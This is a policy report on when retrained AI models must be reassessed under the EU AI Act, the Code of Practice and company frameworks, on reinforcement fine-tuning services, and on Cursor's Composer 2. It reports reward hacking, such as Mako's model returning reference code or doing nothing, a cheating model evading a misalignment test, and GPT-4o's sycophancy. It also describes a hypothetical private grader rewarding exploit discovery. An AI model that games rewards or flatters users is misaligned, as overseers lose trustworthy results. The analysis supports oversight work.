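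The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, after the GPT-4o episode, but even under them the update would not have counted as a new model. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run. Any later development by the provider or on its behalf, whether before or after release, "forms part of the same model's lifecycle rather than giving rise to new models".

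The Commission had earlier considered a rule under which a company's changes to its own model, including fine-tuning, could create a new model. This rule appeared in a working paper but not in the final guidelines, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick. The Commission chose a broad definition because developers build models in overlapping steps, for example by merging weights or training one model on another's outputs, so it is hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

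The final rule doesn't limit how much further a developer can train its own model before it counts as a new one. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which share their pre-trained weights, would count as one model despite the gap between their scores. Even a developer that used as much compute for RL as for pre-training would still have the same model. If another company did that training, it would far exceed the one-third criterion and become a provider.

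For the original developer, the duties continue through all of this:

- It must keep its technical documentation up to date, both the version for the authorities and the version for companies that build on the model.
- Its copyright policy must cover the later training too.
- If the model is a systemic-risk model, it must assess and reduce those risks continuously. The European Commission expects more thorough work at regular intervals and "before key decisions in the lifecycle".

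A developer cannot escape its duties by calling a large update minor, because the duties don't depend on the size of the update. But the timing of a renewed check is less clear than for a new model. A new model needs its documents when it goes on the market, and if it meets the systemic-risk threshold, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. Retraining usually triggers no such deadline, so the timing depends on what "continuously" and "up to date" mean in practice. Openly licensed models below the systemic-risk class may have no technical documentation to update, because the Act exempts many of them.

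Further training can still have legal consequences in two situations. The first is when it takes the model's cumulative compute past 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. A model that had used 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP would cross that threshold with 5% more. Under the guidelines, providers just below the threshold should monitor their compute throughout the model's lifecycle and notify the Commission if they reach it. But the guidelines also allow estimates with a 30% error margin, which is much larger than 5%. A provider might also argue that later training should not count, because a recital of the Act refers to computation used "prior to deployment". The guidelines' reference to the whole lifecycle suggests that the Commission would disagree.

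The other situation arises when a provider has persuaded the Commission that its model, though above the threshold, does not belong in the systemic-risk class. If the facts behind that decision change substantially, the provider must notify the Commission again. A round of RL that made a mediocre model one of the most capable would surely count as a substantial change. But if a model is already in the systemic-risk class, as the leading ones are, there is no further threshold for more training to cross.

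### Does an old model keep its extra time?

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. Since later training does not create a new model, a developer could release a model in 2024, retrain it in 2026 and apparently keep the 2027 deadline. The European Commission supports this reading in one sentence, saying that the transition covers such models "throughout their entire lifecycle". The Commission's *General FAQ* gives the 2027 date with no exception for retrained models.

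| What the developer does | Date for compliance |
|---|---|
| Releases a model in 2024 and adds RL in 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Finishes pre-training in June 2025 but first releases the model that September | On release |
| Starts a new large pre-training run and releases the result in 2026 | On release |

DeepSeek, for example, released V3 in December 2024. V3.1 and V3.2 came out after the August 2025 date, but both continue from V3's pre-trained weights. V3.2 had a much larger post-training budget than V3, but under the Commission's interpretation it probably still counts as the 2024 model, so DeepSeek would have until August 2027 to comply.

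This makes little difference for DeepSeek. V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual approximation (six operations for each active parameter and each token), so the model is not presumed to pose systemic risk under the Act. Because its licence is open, the main duties that the transition could postpone are a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. For a closed systemic-risk model, the transition would also postpone the duty to assess dangerous capabilities, including any that the provider had recently added.

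A court might not accept that result. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. An opponent could argue that the extra two years were meant to help companies whose models already existed, particularly where records of old training data were missing, but a company that starts an RL run in 2026 can document it as it goes. Still, the Commission enforces these rules and has said how it reads them, so the generous interpretation applies in practice for the remaining eight months.

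Outsiders cannot tell from the version number which date applies, because a product with a new name may be built on an old pre-training run. Developers often do not disclose this.

### What the Code of Practice requires after an update

The Act leaves the details of how a provider should assess systemic risks to other documents. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains them in its chapter on safety and security. The code is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and Meta has refused.

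Signatories agree to two levels of testing. The lower level is "lighter-touch model evaluations", which may be fully automated, at trigger points that the provider chooses and justifies in its own safety framework. These points may depend on "time, training compute, development stages, user access, inference compute, and/or affordances". Inference compute is the computation a model uses while answering, and affordances are the tools and access it has.

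The code lets a provider run these tests either after every 50% increase in training compute or whenever it is about to release changed weights, as long as it can justify its choice. The choice matters a lot for RL. R1 and DeepSWE both made large gains with little extra compute, and only testing before each release would catch them.

The upper level is a full assessment. The provider identifies the systemic risks, tests and estimates them, decides whether they are acceptable, and reduces them if they are not. It must do this before the model first goes on the market, and again whenever its Model Report needs an update. The Model Report is the document in which the provider explains to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, why the risks are acceptable. An update is due when the provider has "reasonable grounds to believe" that this justification "has been materially undermined".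 The code gives five examples of such grounds:

1. One of the conditions that the provider itself listed as ending the justification has come about.
2. There has been, or will be, a material change in the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances", for instance through "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute". Propensities are what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do.
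3. Its "use and/or integrations into AI systems" have changed materially or are about to.
4. "Serious incidents and/or near misses" have occurred with this model or a similar one.
5. Other developments, such as much better test methods, suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

The second example describes the subject of this report almost exactly. The code also lists autonomous operation, long-range planning and computer use among the capabilities that can create systemic risk, so a provider could not easily dismiss a large gain from agentic RL as irrelevant.

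When a provider deliberately changes a model and releases the change, it must finish the full assessment and the new report "before the change is made available on the market". If something else triggers the update, the provider has "a reasonable amount of time". This looser deadline seems to cover a retrained version that the developer uses only internally, where an agent may have access to valuable code and computers. A provider must also update the report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model will replace it within a month, or it qualifies as "similarly safe or safer".

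The AI Office doesn't approve releases in advance. It receives the updated report within five business days of the provider's internal approval, though a provider acting in good faith can send it up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version at once. The office may therefore first read about an update after the public has begun using it.

Most of the renewed check is therefore the developer's own work. For a full assessment, the provider must also bring in qualified independent evaluators. If it searched early and found none, it may proceed without them, provided it allows for the extra uncertainty. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself, order a provider to withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. How often it can use these powers depends on how many staff it has. The code's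 chairs urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people, in a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter*.

These rules probably would not have stopped the GPT-4o update. The duty arises when the provider has grounds to believe that the model has changed materially, but OpenAI expected a subtle update, and its tests mostly confirmed that expectation. The expert testers' comments might have counted as grounds, but only if somebody had connected flattery with a systemic risk. The code mentions public mental health as something to consider, and the four risks that every signatory must examine include harmful manipulation. However, the code's entry on manipulation concerns the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, and a model that tells people what they want to hear is not an obvious example. The rules would have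 been more useful after the release, when complaints gave OpenAI plain evidence.

Agentic RL should be easier to catch, because the developer starts the run to raise a capability and measures the gain during training. The developer would find it hard to say afterwards that it had no reason to expect a change.

The code also requires the Model Report to describe, in general terms, how the provider intends to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ in capabilities and propensities. The provider must leave a safety margin that allows for improvements after the assessment. A developer that plans several rounds of agentic RL could therefore assess the model against the abilities it expects after the last round, but the code does not allow that forecast to replace testing the result.

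### The exemption for similarly safe models

Some updates qualify for lighter treatment. The provider compares the updated version with a "safe reference model", a model that has either been through the full process or been on the market since before the code's publication in July 2025. The provider must know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. Under the code's glossary, these comparisons are between single versions, so the reference can be the previous version of the same model.

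The updated version counts as similarly safe for a particular risk if it meets three conditions. First, the provider foresees no "materially different systemic risk scenario". Second, its scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks are "all lower than or equal to" those of the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, though the provider may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. Third, there are "no known differences" between the two models that could be expected to materially increase the risk.

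If a version qualifies, the provider needs no independent evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly update. The provider must still justify the comparison in its Model Report.

Whether a retrained agent would qualify depends heavily on which benchmarks the provider uses. A provider that compared V3 and R1 only on general knowledge might call the difference minor, but it could not if it compared their mathematics scores. DeepSWE's gain in repairing software would clearly disqualify it on a software benchmark, which a provider should use when assessing the risk of cyberattacks. Another weakness of the condition about known differences is that a provider does not know about a difference it has never tested for. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, so it had no score to compare.

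### The companies' own triggers

Developers had their own retesting rules before the EU did. Since 2023, several companies have published safety frameworks that describe when they test for dangerous capabilities and what they do if they find them. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, such frameworks later served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. California now requires large developers to publish certain information when they release a substantially modified model.

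The early versions had numerical triggers. Most used "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for improvements in method, so a more efficient technique counts as extra compute.

| Company | Earlier trigger | Trigger in the later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements (2024) | A Risk Report every three to six months, and an added explanation when a significantly more capable model comes out in between (2026) |
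| OpenAI | A twofold increase in effective compute (2023) | Any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold that existing safeguards do not cover (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | A sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of progress in fine-tuning (2024) | A later version with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance (2025) |

All three companies have replaced numerical thresholds with judgment in deciding when to retest a model. The example triggers in OpenAI's later framework include incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains and significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model. This is sensible for RL, because a small run can have a large effect. But "unexpectedly" makes the trigger awkward, because the company has to run some tests before it knows whether a gain is larger than expected.

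Anthropic's former rule shows how a calendar trigger can require a new assessment. Under its 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model with its standard safeguards if the model's capabilities were far enough from the danger thresholds. It had to carry out a new comprehensive assessment once either the compute or the six-month condition was met. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, it judged that the model met neither condition relative to Opus 4, released in May. It ran some automated tests anyway and kept the same safeguards. If Anthropic had kept improving Opus 4 in small steps, the six-month condition would eventually have required a full assessment, however little compute the steps had used.

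Anthropic replaced that system in February 2026 with version 3.0. Risk Reports keep part of the calendar rule because they come at regular intervals, but each one covers the company's models together, so it need not include a full set of new tests on each model. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, includes a procedure for external review of the reports. Some of the revisions in between were small. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research and said the change did not significantly affect the policy's substance. Still, a company that can rewrite its trigger several times in five months has made a weaker promise than a regulator would accept.

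In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding agent and a point release in its GPT-5 series. According to the model's system card (the developer's public report on its abilities and safety tests), OpenAI carried over from earlier GPT-5 models the decision to treat it as highly capable in biology, along with the related safeguards. OpenAI tested the new model's cyber abilities afresh and, for the first time, treated a model as "High" in that category. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the "High" threshold, but could not rule it out.

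Carrying over a finding of safety is riskier than carrying over a finding of danger, which at worst leads to an unnecessary safeguard. If OpenAI had also reused the previous version's cyber rating, it would have released the new agent in a lower category. The card shows that OpenAI treated the two ratings differently, but the version number 5.3 doesn't show how much RL or other training separated the model from its predecessor.

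### Must every update go through every test?

Developers object, with some justification, that complete retesting would be impractical. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic-risk evaluations. GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year, so five full rounds, one after another, would have taken at least 100 working days. Safety fixes would have had to wait for retesting just as new features did. Independent evaluators would need time as well, and there are few of them. During the drafting of the code, industry also objected to compulsory reports every six months, arguing that they would take safety engineers away from useful work to produce redundant documents. It preferred reporting only after major shifts in a model's risk.

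The code already limits how much a provider must reassess. A provider does not have to repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate", and it can use automated tests to decide whether a full assessment is necessary. The burden also falls on few companies. In the Future of Life Institute's edition, the chairs wrote that they had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They warned, however, that the compute threshold might soon cover hundreds of models unless the Commission raised it or found a better criterion.

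It is harder for a developer to know which parts are still appropriate. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but they did not ask their testers to look for it in April 2025 because the update was about other things. After the rollback, OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". RL often has effects outside the tasks in the training set. R1-Zero, for example, lost about 40 points in following format instructions. A developer that retests only what it meant to change will miss these effects.

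A reasonable compromise is for the developer to run a broad set of automated tests on every set of weights it releases, and to reserve slow expert review for updates where those tests or the training plan suggest a material change. This would cost little compared with the training. The automated tests would have caught the loss in R1-Zero, and they would catch sycophancy now that OpenAI has a test for it.

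The code's rules would not necessarily catch a gradual change. Suppose a developer releases ten updates, each of which adds two points to an agent's score on some dangerous task. Each update looks minor compared with the version before it, and each can become the safe reference for the next once it has completed the code's process and the AI Office has received its report. After the tenth, the agent scores 20 points higher than it did before the first, and independent evaluators may not have examined any of the ten versions. The six-monthly report does not reliably prevent this, because a model judged similarly safe is exempt from it. Comparing every update with the last version that outsiders tested would prevent it, and would require no extra testing until the difference became material.

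## What can customers train through a reinforcement fine-tuning service, and what does the provider check?

In a reinforcement fine-tuning service, the customer chooses what to reward, whereas OpenAI's own staff made that choice when it retrained GPT-4o. The provider still holds the weights when training ends, so it can test the new version before anyone uses it. OpenAI does this for every job and has published the list of things it tests for. The list covers only what the model might write, not any capabilities it gained in training.

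### One job from start to finish

The worked example in OpenAI's guide is mundane and probably typical. A fictional company receives questionnaires about its security ("Do you have a dedicated security team?") and wants a model to fill them in from its written policy. For each question, the model must answer yes, no or "needs review", and explain why. The model being trained is o4-mini, a small reasoning model from April 2025 and the only one listed in the guide for this training.

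The customer uploads example questions with reference answers, and defines a grader. Here the grader has two parts:

reward = 0.5 × verdict + 0.5 × explanation

The score is the average of two parts. The verdict gets 1 if it matches the reference and 0 otherwise, and GPT-4o grades the explanation from 0 to 1. A right verdict with an explanation graded 0.5 earns 0.75. A wrong verdict can still earn 0.5 if the explanation gets full marks, so a customer who cares mostly about the verdict would want to change the formula.

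The training file can hold up to 50,000 examples, though OpenAI suggests starting with several dozen to a few hundred. When the job starts, software screens the files for safety. The guide does not list what the software looks for.

Then the training loop runs. In step 10 of 20 of a real job, whose log the guide reprints, the model produced about 500 responses, with an average of 3,330 tokens of reasoning each. Sampling, updating the weights and testing the result took 12 minutes altogether. At that pace, the whole job would take about four hours.

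At regular intervals, the service measures the model's average reward on a separate set of questions and saves a checkpoint. It keeps the three checkpoints with the highest reward. If the grader has a flaw, the highest-scoring checkpoint may be the one that exploits it best. This is one reason OpenAI tells customers to look at the model's answers before they deploy it. A customer can also pause a job partway through and resume it later. Pausing produces a model that the customer can use once it passes the safety screening.

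After the last step, OpenAI runs its safety test. If the model passes, the customer can use it under its own name through the same interface as any other OpenAI model.

### What the 13 categories cover

Eight of the 13 categories deal with hate, threats, violence, sexual content and self-harm. Three more cover propaganda, instructions for illicit acts, and advice that breaks OpenAI's policies. The last two concern sensitive data. If too many of the model's answers fail under any category's threshold, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category it failed. The customer can then change the training data and try again.

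The guide gives neither the thresholds nor the number of questions in the test, so an outsider can't judge how strict it is. The test may also give inconsistent results. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that a model had failed after training with the same data and settings as an earlier model that had passed. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this.

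The test is still useful because further training can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it to, and a customer training a model on tax questions is unlikely to check whether it will now explain how to make a weapon. OpenAI tests for this automatically every time.

But the test has no category for autonomy, skill at cyberattacks or the ability to finish long tasks. The closest category, illicit acts, should catch a model that gives hacking instructions when asked, but it only measures whether the model is willing to give them. A model could refuse all such requests and still have become much better at finding weaknesses in software when asked to review code, a legitimate task that uses skills an attacker could also use.

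The provider's checks also don't cover deception or cheating. Wang and colleagues' cheating model passed even a test written to find misalignment, so questions about hate and self-harm would be even less likely to reveal that kind of change.

A full assessment after every fine-tuning job would be absurd. OpenAI could argue that it assessed o4-mini for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, and that a four-hour job on questionnaires will not make a small model dangerous. That argument holds for the great majority of jobs, but it is weaker when the customer is deliberately training an agent, and OpenAI built a second version of the service for those customers.

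### Agent RFT: training with the customer's own tools

In an ordinary job, a grader can score a tool call that the model writes, but the call doesn't run. In Agent RFT, the customer's tools run, and the results go into the model's context before it decides what to do next.

OpenAI labels every call with an identifier for the attempt, or rollout, it belongs to. This lets the customer's server track hundreds of attempts at once and grade each on everything the model did, including the steps before the final answer. For example, a grader shown in the AI Engineer talk gives −1 to an attempt that reaches an eleventh tool call and 0.7 to one that finishes within ten, which teaches the model to avoid unnecessary calls.

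In the talk *Fine Tuning the Enterprise*, Zi and Hang of OpenAI's fine-tuning team described a complete reinforcement fine-tuning run. The model had to answer numerical questions about companies' financial reports, such as Intel's five-year return to shareholders. The standard benchmark gives the model the right report. OpenAI made it harder by giving the model 2,800 documents, three tools to search, list and open them, and a limit of ten tool calls. Over about 50 training steps, the average reward on held-out questions rose from 0.53 to 0.65. The model also made fewer tool calls and used less reasoning.

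OpenAI's two talks report the following results from customers:

| Customer | The agent's job | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Cognition | Choosing which files to edit in a software project | 10 points better, and 4 steps instead of 8 to 10 |
| Qodo | Answering questions about large collections of code | Share of relevant facts found rose from 0.68 to 0.74 |
| Cosine | Writing code for large companies, with about 30 tools | Runs of more than 100 messages largely disappeared |
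| Mako | Writing fast programs for graphics chips | Best of three attempts beat the previous record by 72% |
| Ambience | Matching diagnoses to 70,000 billing codes | 5 points better, and 18% faster |
| Rogo | Financial analysis with citations | 21% better at supporting claims with evidence |

OpenAI chose these success stories for an audience of potential customers. Nobody in the talks named the benchmark behind Mako's 72% or the measure behind Cognition's ten points. The figures show what is possible with a good grader and help from OpenAI's staff, and a typical customer should expect less.

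Very little data was needed. Cognition gained five points from about 100 examples and ten points from about 1,000. Mako used about 100 prompts.

The results most relevant to a check on autonomy concern wasted effort. Before training, Qodo's agent occasionally made more than 15 tool calls for one question. Afterwards it usually made between two and four. Cosine's agent, which had a terminal and a web browser, stopped producing aimless runs of a hundred messages. Eliminating these failures changes an average score only a little and would not show up in any of the 13 categories, but they are the failures that make a manager keep a person watching the agent.

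Mako's case is the most worrying of the six, partly because the model was trained to write faster programs for graphics chips. Such programs make AI training cheaper, so developers have reason to track this skill in their safety frameworks. The model also cheated more inventively than in the other five cases. Early in training, it returned the reference code or wrote programs that did nothing. Mako's staff read the rollouts, found seven such tricks, and had a second model give a zero to any attempt that used one. They also added a program that checked whether the new code existed and ran. OpenAI's safety test would not have found the cheating, which Mako caught because it made the results useless.

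### What the provider cannot see

In the security questionnaire job, OpenAI holds everything that shapes the model: the questions, the reference answers and the grader. In Agent RFT, it may hold much less. Zi and Hang explained that a customer with sensitive data can keep the grader on its own server, and that OpenAI needs only the score it returns. The screening software can then read the prompts but not the rule for rewarding behaviour.

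In a hypothetical case, a customer uploads a thousand harmless-looking requests to review code for weaknesses. The customer's grader then tries to exploit each weakness the model reports and gives a high score only if the attack works. Because the grader is private, the provider sees only the code, the model's answers and a rising average score.

OpenAI tests the model for safety after a job ends or when the customer pauses it, but by then the partly trained model has already made thousands of calls to the customer's tools. An audience member asked what customers do when a tool is unsafe to use in training, for instance because it takes real actions. Hang answered that some build imitations, which work well for teaching a model to write correct commands but badly for teaching it to reason about the results. Customers therefore have a reason to connect the real tool. Cognition avoided the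 problem by giving every rollout its own virtual machine with its own copy of the code.

Neither talk mentions an extra safety test for models trained as agents.

### What protects against misuse

OpenAI's usage policies, which forbid cyberattacks among other things, apply to customers' versions of its models as well as the originals. Because every request to a customer's model passes through OpenAI's servers, the company can enforce these policies by looking for abuse, closing accounts or switching models off. In *Deprecations*, its list of models being retired, OpenAI promises customers at least six months' notice for most models but reserves the right to act faster if safety requires it.

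These are real obstacles for a customer who wants to do harm, but they matter much less when an honest customer succeeds in training a better agent. If Cosine's agent can now work unattended for an hour, Cosine has broken no policy and OpenAI's abuse monitoring has no violation to detect. Yet the agent may be far more capable than the base model OpenAI described at release. The guide leaves that assessment to customers, telling them to "conduct your own evaluations" to make sure the model suits their purpose. Customers usually want a better agent, so their tests will measure how well it performs.

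It is unclear who should be legally responsible for such a model, since OpenAI runs the training but the customer decides what the training rewards.

### OpenAI closes its platform

OpenAI is winding down the platform in three steps. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start. On 2 July, OpenAI also blocked organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until 6 January 2027.

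OpenAI gave no reason for the decision in its notice. A customer who posted the company's email in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* wondered whether it was meant to save money. There is no evidence that safety was a factor.

Reinforcement learning on the platform is due to end before January, because the two models on which customers could run it are scheduled to shut down first. OpenAI will retire o4-mini and all its fine-tuned versions on 23 October 2026, and the original August 2025 release of GPT-5 on 11 December, if it keeps to its schedule. The platform's last weeks will therefore be useful mainly to customers who train by imitation. The schedule also shows how much power a provider has when it keeps the weights. Even a customer that spent months on its grader will lose its trained o4-mini when OpenAI shuts down the base model.

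The customer keeps the grader, the tools and the tasks, which make up most of the work. Hang was asked what happens when a better base model comes out, and said the customer picks it from a menu and runs the training again. Moving to another company works the same way but takes more effort.

### What remains in December 2026

Microsoft still sells RL on OpenAI's own models. *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the guide for its Foundry platform, lists o4-mini and GPT-5. Microsoft also advertises an agentic version, in which GPT-5 calls the customer's tools while it reasons. At the end of May 2026, three weeks after OpenAI began closing its platform, Microsoft (2026) moved GPT-5 training from a preview to full commercial support. Customers must apply for access, so Microsoft can reject them before training starts, but it has not published its criteria. Foundry also pauses any job whose cost reaches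 $5,000 to prevent surprise bills, but a customer who resumes the job faces no further limit.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a test much like OpenAI's. Software holds a simulated conversation with the trained model and looks for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the model produces too much of any of these, the customer cannot deploy it. OpenAI's test covers 13 categories rather than four, and neither test has a category for capability. The page names only GPT-4 and two versions of GPT-4o, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 models trained by RL go through the same test.

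Amazon has two reinforcement fine-tuning services. The simpler one is part of Bedrock, its platform for running models. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists three models that customers can train, which are Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite and two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. Training uses GRPO, the algorithm that Microsoft's Mage Team used. The customer either writes a short program to grade the model's answers or has another model judge them.

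SageMaker, Amazon's platform for machine-learning specialists, goes much further. In June 2026, AWS announced what is in effect a successor to Agent RFT in *Amazon SageMaker AI launches multi-turn reinforcement learning for AI agent model customization* (2026). The customer connects its own agent, SageMaker runs the rollouts and the training, and the reward covers the whole sequence of decisions. Amazon claims that a small model trained this way can match a large one at the customer's task. The customer pays by the token and needs no hardware. According to AWS's *Model customization on Amazon SageMaker AI*, customers can also write their own training loop. The reward function then runs on the customer's machine, and Amazon, like OpenAI before it, does not need to see it.

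| Service | Models open to RL | Live tools in training | Safety test afterwards | Can the customer take the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (closing) | o4-mini, and GPT-5 for selected customers | Yes, in Agent RFT | 13 content categories; failure blocks the model | No |
| Microsoft Foundry | o4-mini, and GPT-5 by approval | Yes, with GPT-5 | Four content categories, documented for GPT-4 models | No |
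| Amazon Bedrock | Nova 2 Lite, gpt-oss-20B, Qwen3 32B | None described | None described | Guide covers use on Bedrock only |
| Amazon SageMaker | Open-weight models, including Qwen 3.6 27B and Google's Gemma 31B, and Amazon's Nova Lite 2.0 | Yes | Optional tools for the customer; no blocking described | Yes, if the base model is open-weight |

Smaller companies sell services similar to SageMaker's. Thinking Machines, the company behind *LoRA Without Regret*, launched Tinker in October 2025. Tinker gives customers a few basic commands for sampling from an open-weight model and updating it. Customers write the rest of the training program themselves and can download the trained model. Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, has offered RL with customers' own graders since 2025. In 2025, Google let customers tune its closed Gemini models by giving examples or stating preferences between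 answers. Neither method is RL with a customer's own grader. Customers can use that kind of RL on Gemma, Google's open-weight family, through SageMaker, as the SageMaker row shows.

Providers check the least in the services that give customers the most control. OpenAI tested the trained model, kept the weights and could switch the model off. On SageMaker, a customer can train an open-weight agent with live tools and a private grader, and AWS says the customer owns the weights. AWS includes tools for testing accuracy, bias and safety, but the customer decides whether to run them and what to do about the results.

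Amazon can fairly argue that a strict test on SageMaker would mostly send determined customers to a competitor or to their own hardware, since anyone can download Qwen or gpt-oss and train it elsewhere. But a less determined company without expert staff can now do in an afternoon what AWS says used to require weeks of building infrastructure. For such customers, the service is the only place where anyone else could routinely test the agent.

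SageMaker can trace a trained model back to its training data, which would help anyone who later needed to know what had changed. It keeps this record only if an administrator of the customer's account has switched the feature on, and the record is stored in that account.

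## What happens when other companies train downloadable weights?

When a company trains open weights on computers it controls, no service provider tests the result or can block its release. The best-documented large case of 2026 is Composer 2, a programming agent from the American company Cursor (legally Anysphere). Cursor took Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trained it further in two large stages, and sold the result under its own name.

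### How Cursor turned Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the training in detail. Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active at a time. It first continued the model's pre-training on a large body of text, mostly code, and finished that stage with a short round of supervised fine-tuning. To test whether this preparation helps RL, Cursor trained three copies of a smaller Alibaba model on different amounts of code and then gave each the same RL run. The copies that were better at predicting code before RL earned more reward.

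In the RL stage, the model worked on programming tasks in a close imitation of the product. It could edit files, run commands, and search both the code and the web. It made several attempts at each task, and Cursor rewarded code that was correct, concise and well engineered. When a task grew too long for the model's context, the model wrote itself a summary and continued from there. The final score also applied to the summaries, so the training taught the model to keep going on long tasks.

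Cursor's staff watched for odd habits during training. At one point the model began writing long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at another it stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor added rewards to correct such habits.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, developer's own figure | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0% | – | 61.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.0% | 73.7% |
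| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 50.8% | 61.7% |

The measured improvement depends on the benchmark and on whose score for Kimi K2.5 is used. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 beats Kimi K2.5 by 8.6 points in Cursor's harness, but by less than one point if Moonshot's figure for Kimi K2.5 is right. On CursorBench, the gain is 25 points. Cursor wrote that benchmark from its own engineers' work and runs it in the harness it used for training, which favors Composer 2. But the CursorBench tasks are closer to unsupervised work. The typical solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the SWE-bench tests, and the instructions are much shorter and vaguer. An assessor who rechecked the model using only SWE-bench Multilingual could easily have missed the change.

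When Cursor chose its base model, it compared Kimi K2.5 with two other Chinese models on their knowledge of code, their ability to keep track of edits, and how well they predicted Cursor's own code. It left out agent benchmarks because "agentic and long-horizon capabilities can drastically change during the RL stage". Cursor, an experienced trainer, thus considers a base model's agent score a poor guide to the final model, so a low score gives an assessor little reassurance.

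Cursor's run also provides evidence on whether RL teaches new abilities. During the RL stage, the model's average score rose, and so did the share of problems it solved in at least one of several attempts. The second increase fits Nvidia's ProRL result better than the view that RL only makes solutions the model could already find more reliable.

### How much of the training was Cursor's own

Cursor said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from its Moonshot base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*. Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much compute as Moonshot's, which would be well above the EU's one-third criterion. By comparison, DeepSeek's R1 took about 5% as many chip-hours as the model it was built on.

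The figure is hard to check because Cursor's technical report gives neither the total compute, in chip-hours or FLOP, nor the split between continued pre-training and RL. The RL stage could have been most of Cursor's share or a small part of it.

### How the base model became public

Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. Its announcement gave prices and benchmark scores and mentioned continued pre-training, but did not name the model Cursor had started from. A developer identified it within hours. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* explains that he routed the editor's traffic through a program on his own computer and read the model's identifier, which was in plain text. This would not have worked if Cursor had given the model a neutral internal name.

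Moonshot responded by congratulating Cursor. Its statement, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". Cursor itself then named the base model in the technical report and in Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*, a short summary on its website.

So Cursor had permission, and the secrecy harmed its customers more than it harmed Moonshot. Nobody could look up the underlying model's safety test results without knowing which model it was.

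### What Cursor tested

Besides the coding benchmarks, Cursor tested how well the model follows instructions and handles ambiguous requests and interruptions. Cursor also graded the quality of the code and checked whether the model leaves files alone when the user only asks a question. This last test has some bearing on safety, because an agent that makes unrequested changes is harder to leave unattended.

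The technical report contains no results on whether the model helps attackers, has dangerous capabilities, or refuses harmful requests as often as Kimi K2.5 did. Cursor may have tested these things privately, but a customer with only the published material would have had to rely on tests of the original Kimi K2.5. Those tests were done before Cursor roughly quadrupled the total compute and raised the model's score on long programming jobs by 25 points.

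During training, Cursor ran each attempt in its own virtual machine and passed all internet traffic through a filter that could block requests. These precautions protected the outside world from a half-trained agent, but nobody could learn from them how the finished agent behaves.

### Two more products

Cursor has since released Composer 2.5, trained from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. This time Cursor's announcement, *Composer 2.5*, names the base model. It attributes the improvement to more training, harder tasks and more complex RL environments. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model ranked third on an independent index of coding agents. Both releases started from the same Moonshot weights, so all the improvement between them came from Cursor.

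Cursor may soon stop using Chinese weights because of the geopolitical risk, and it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, according to *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026).

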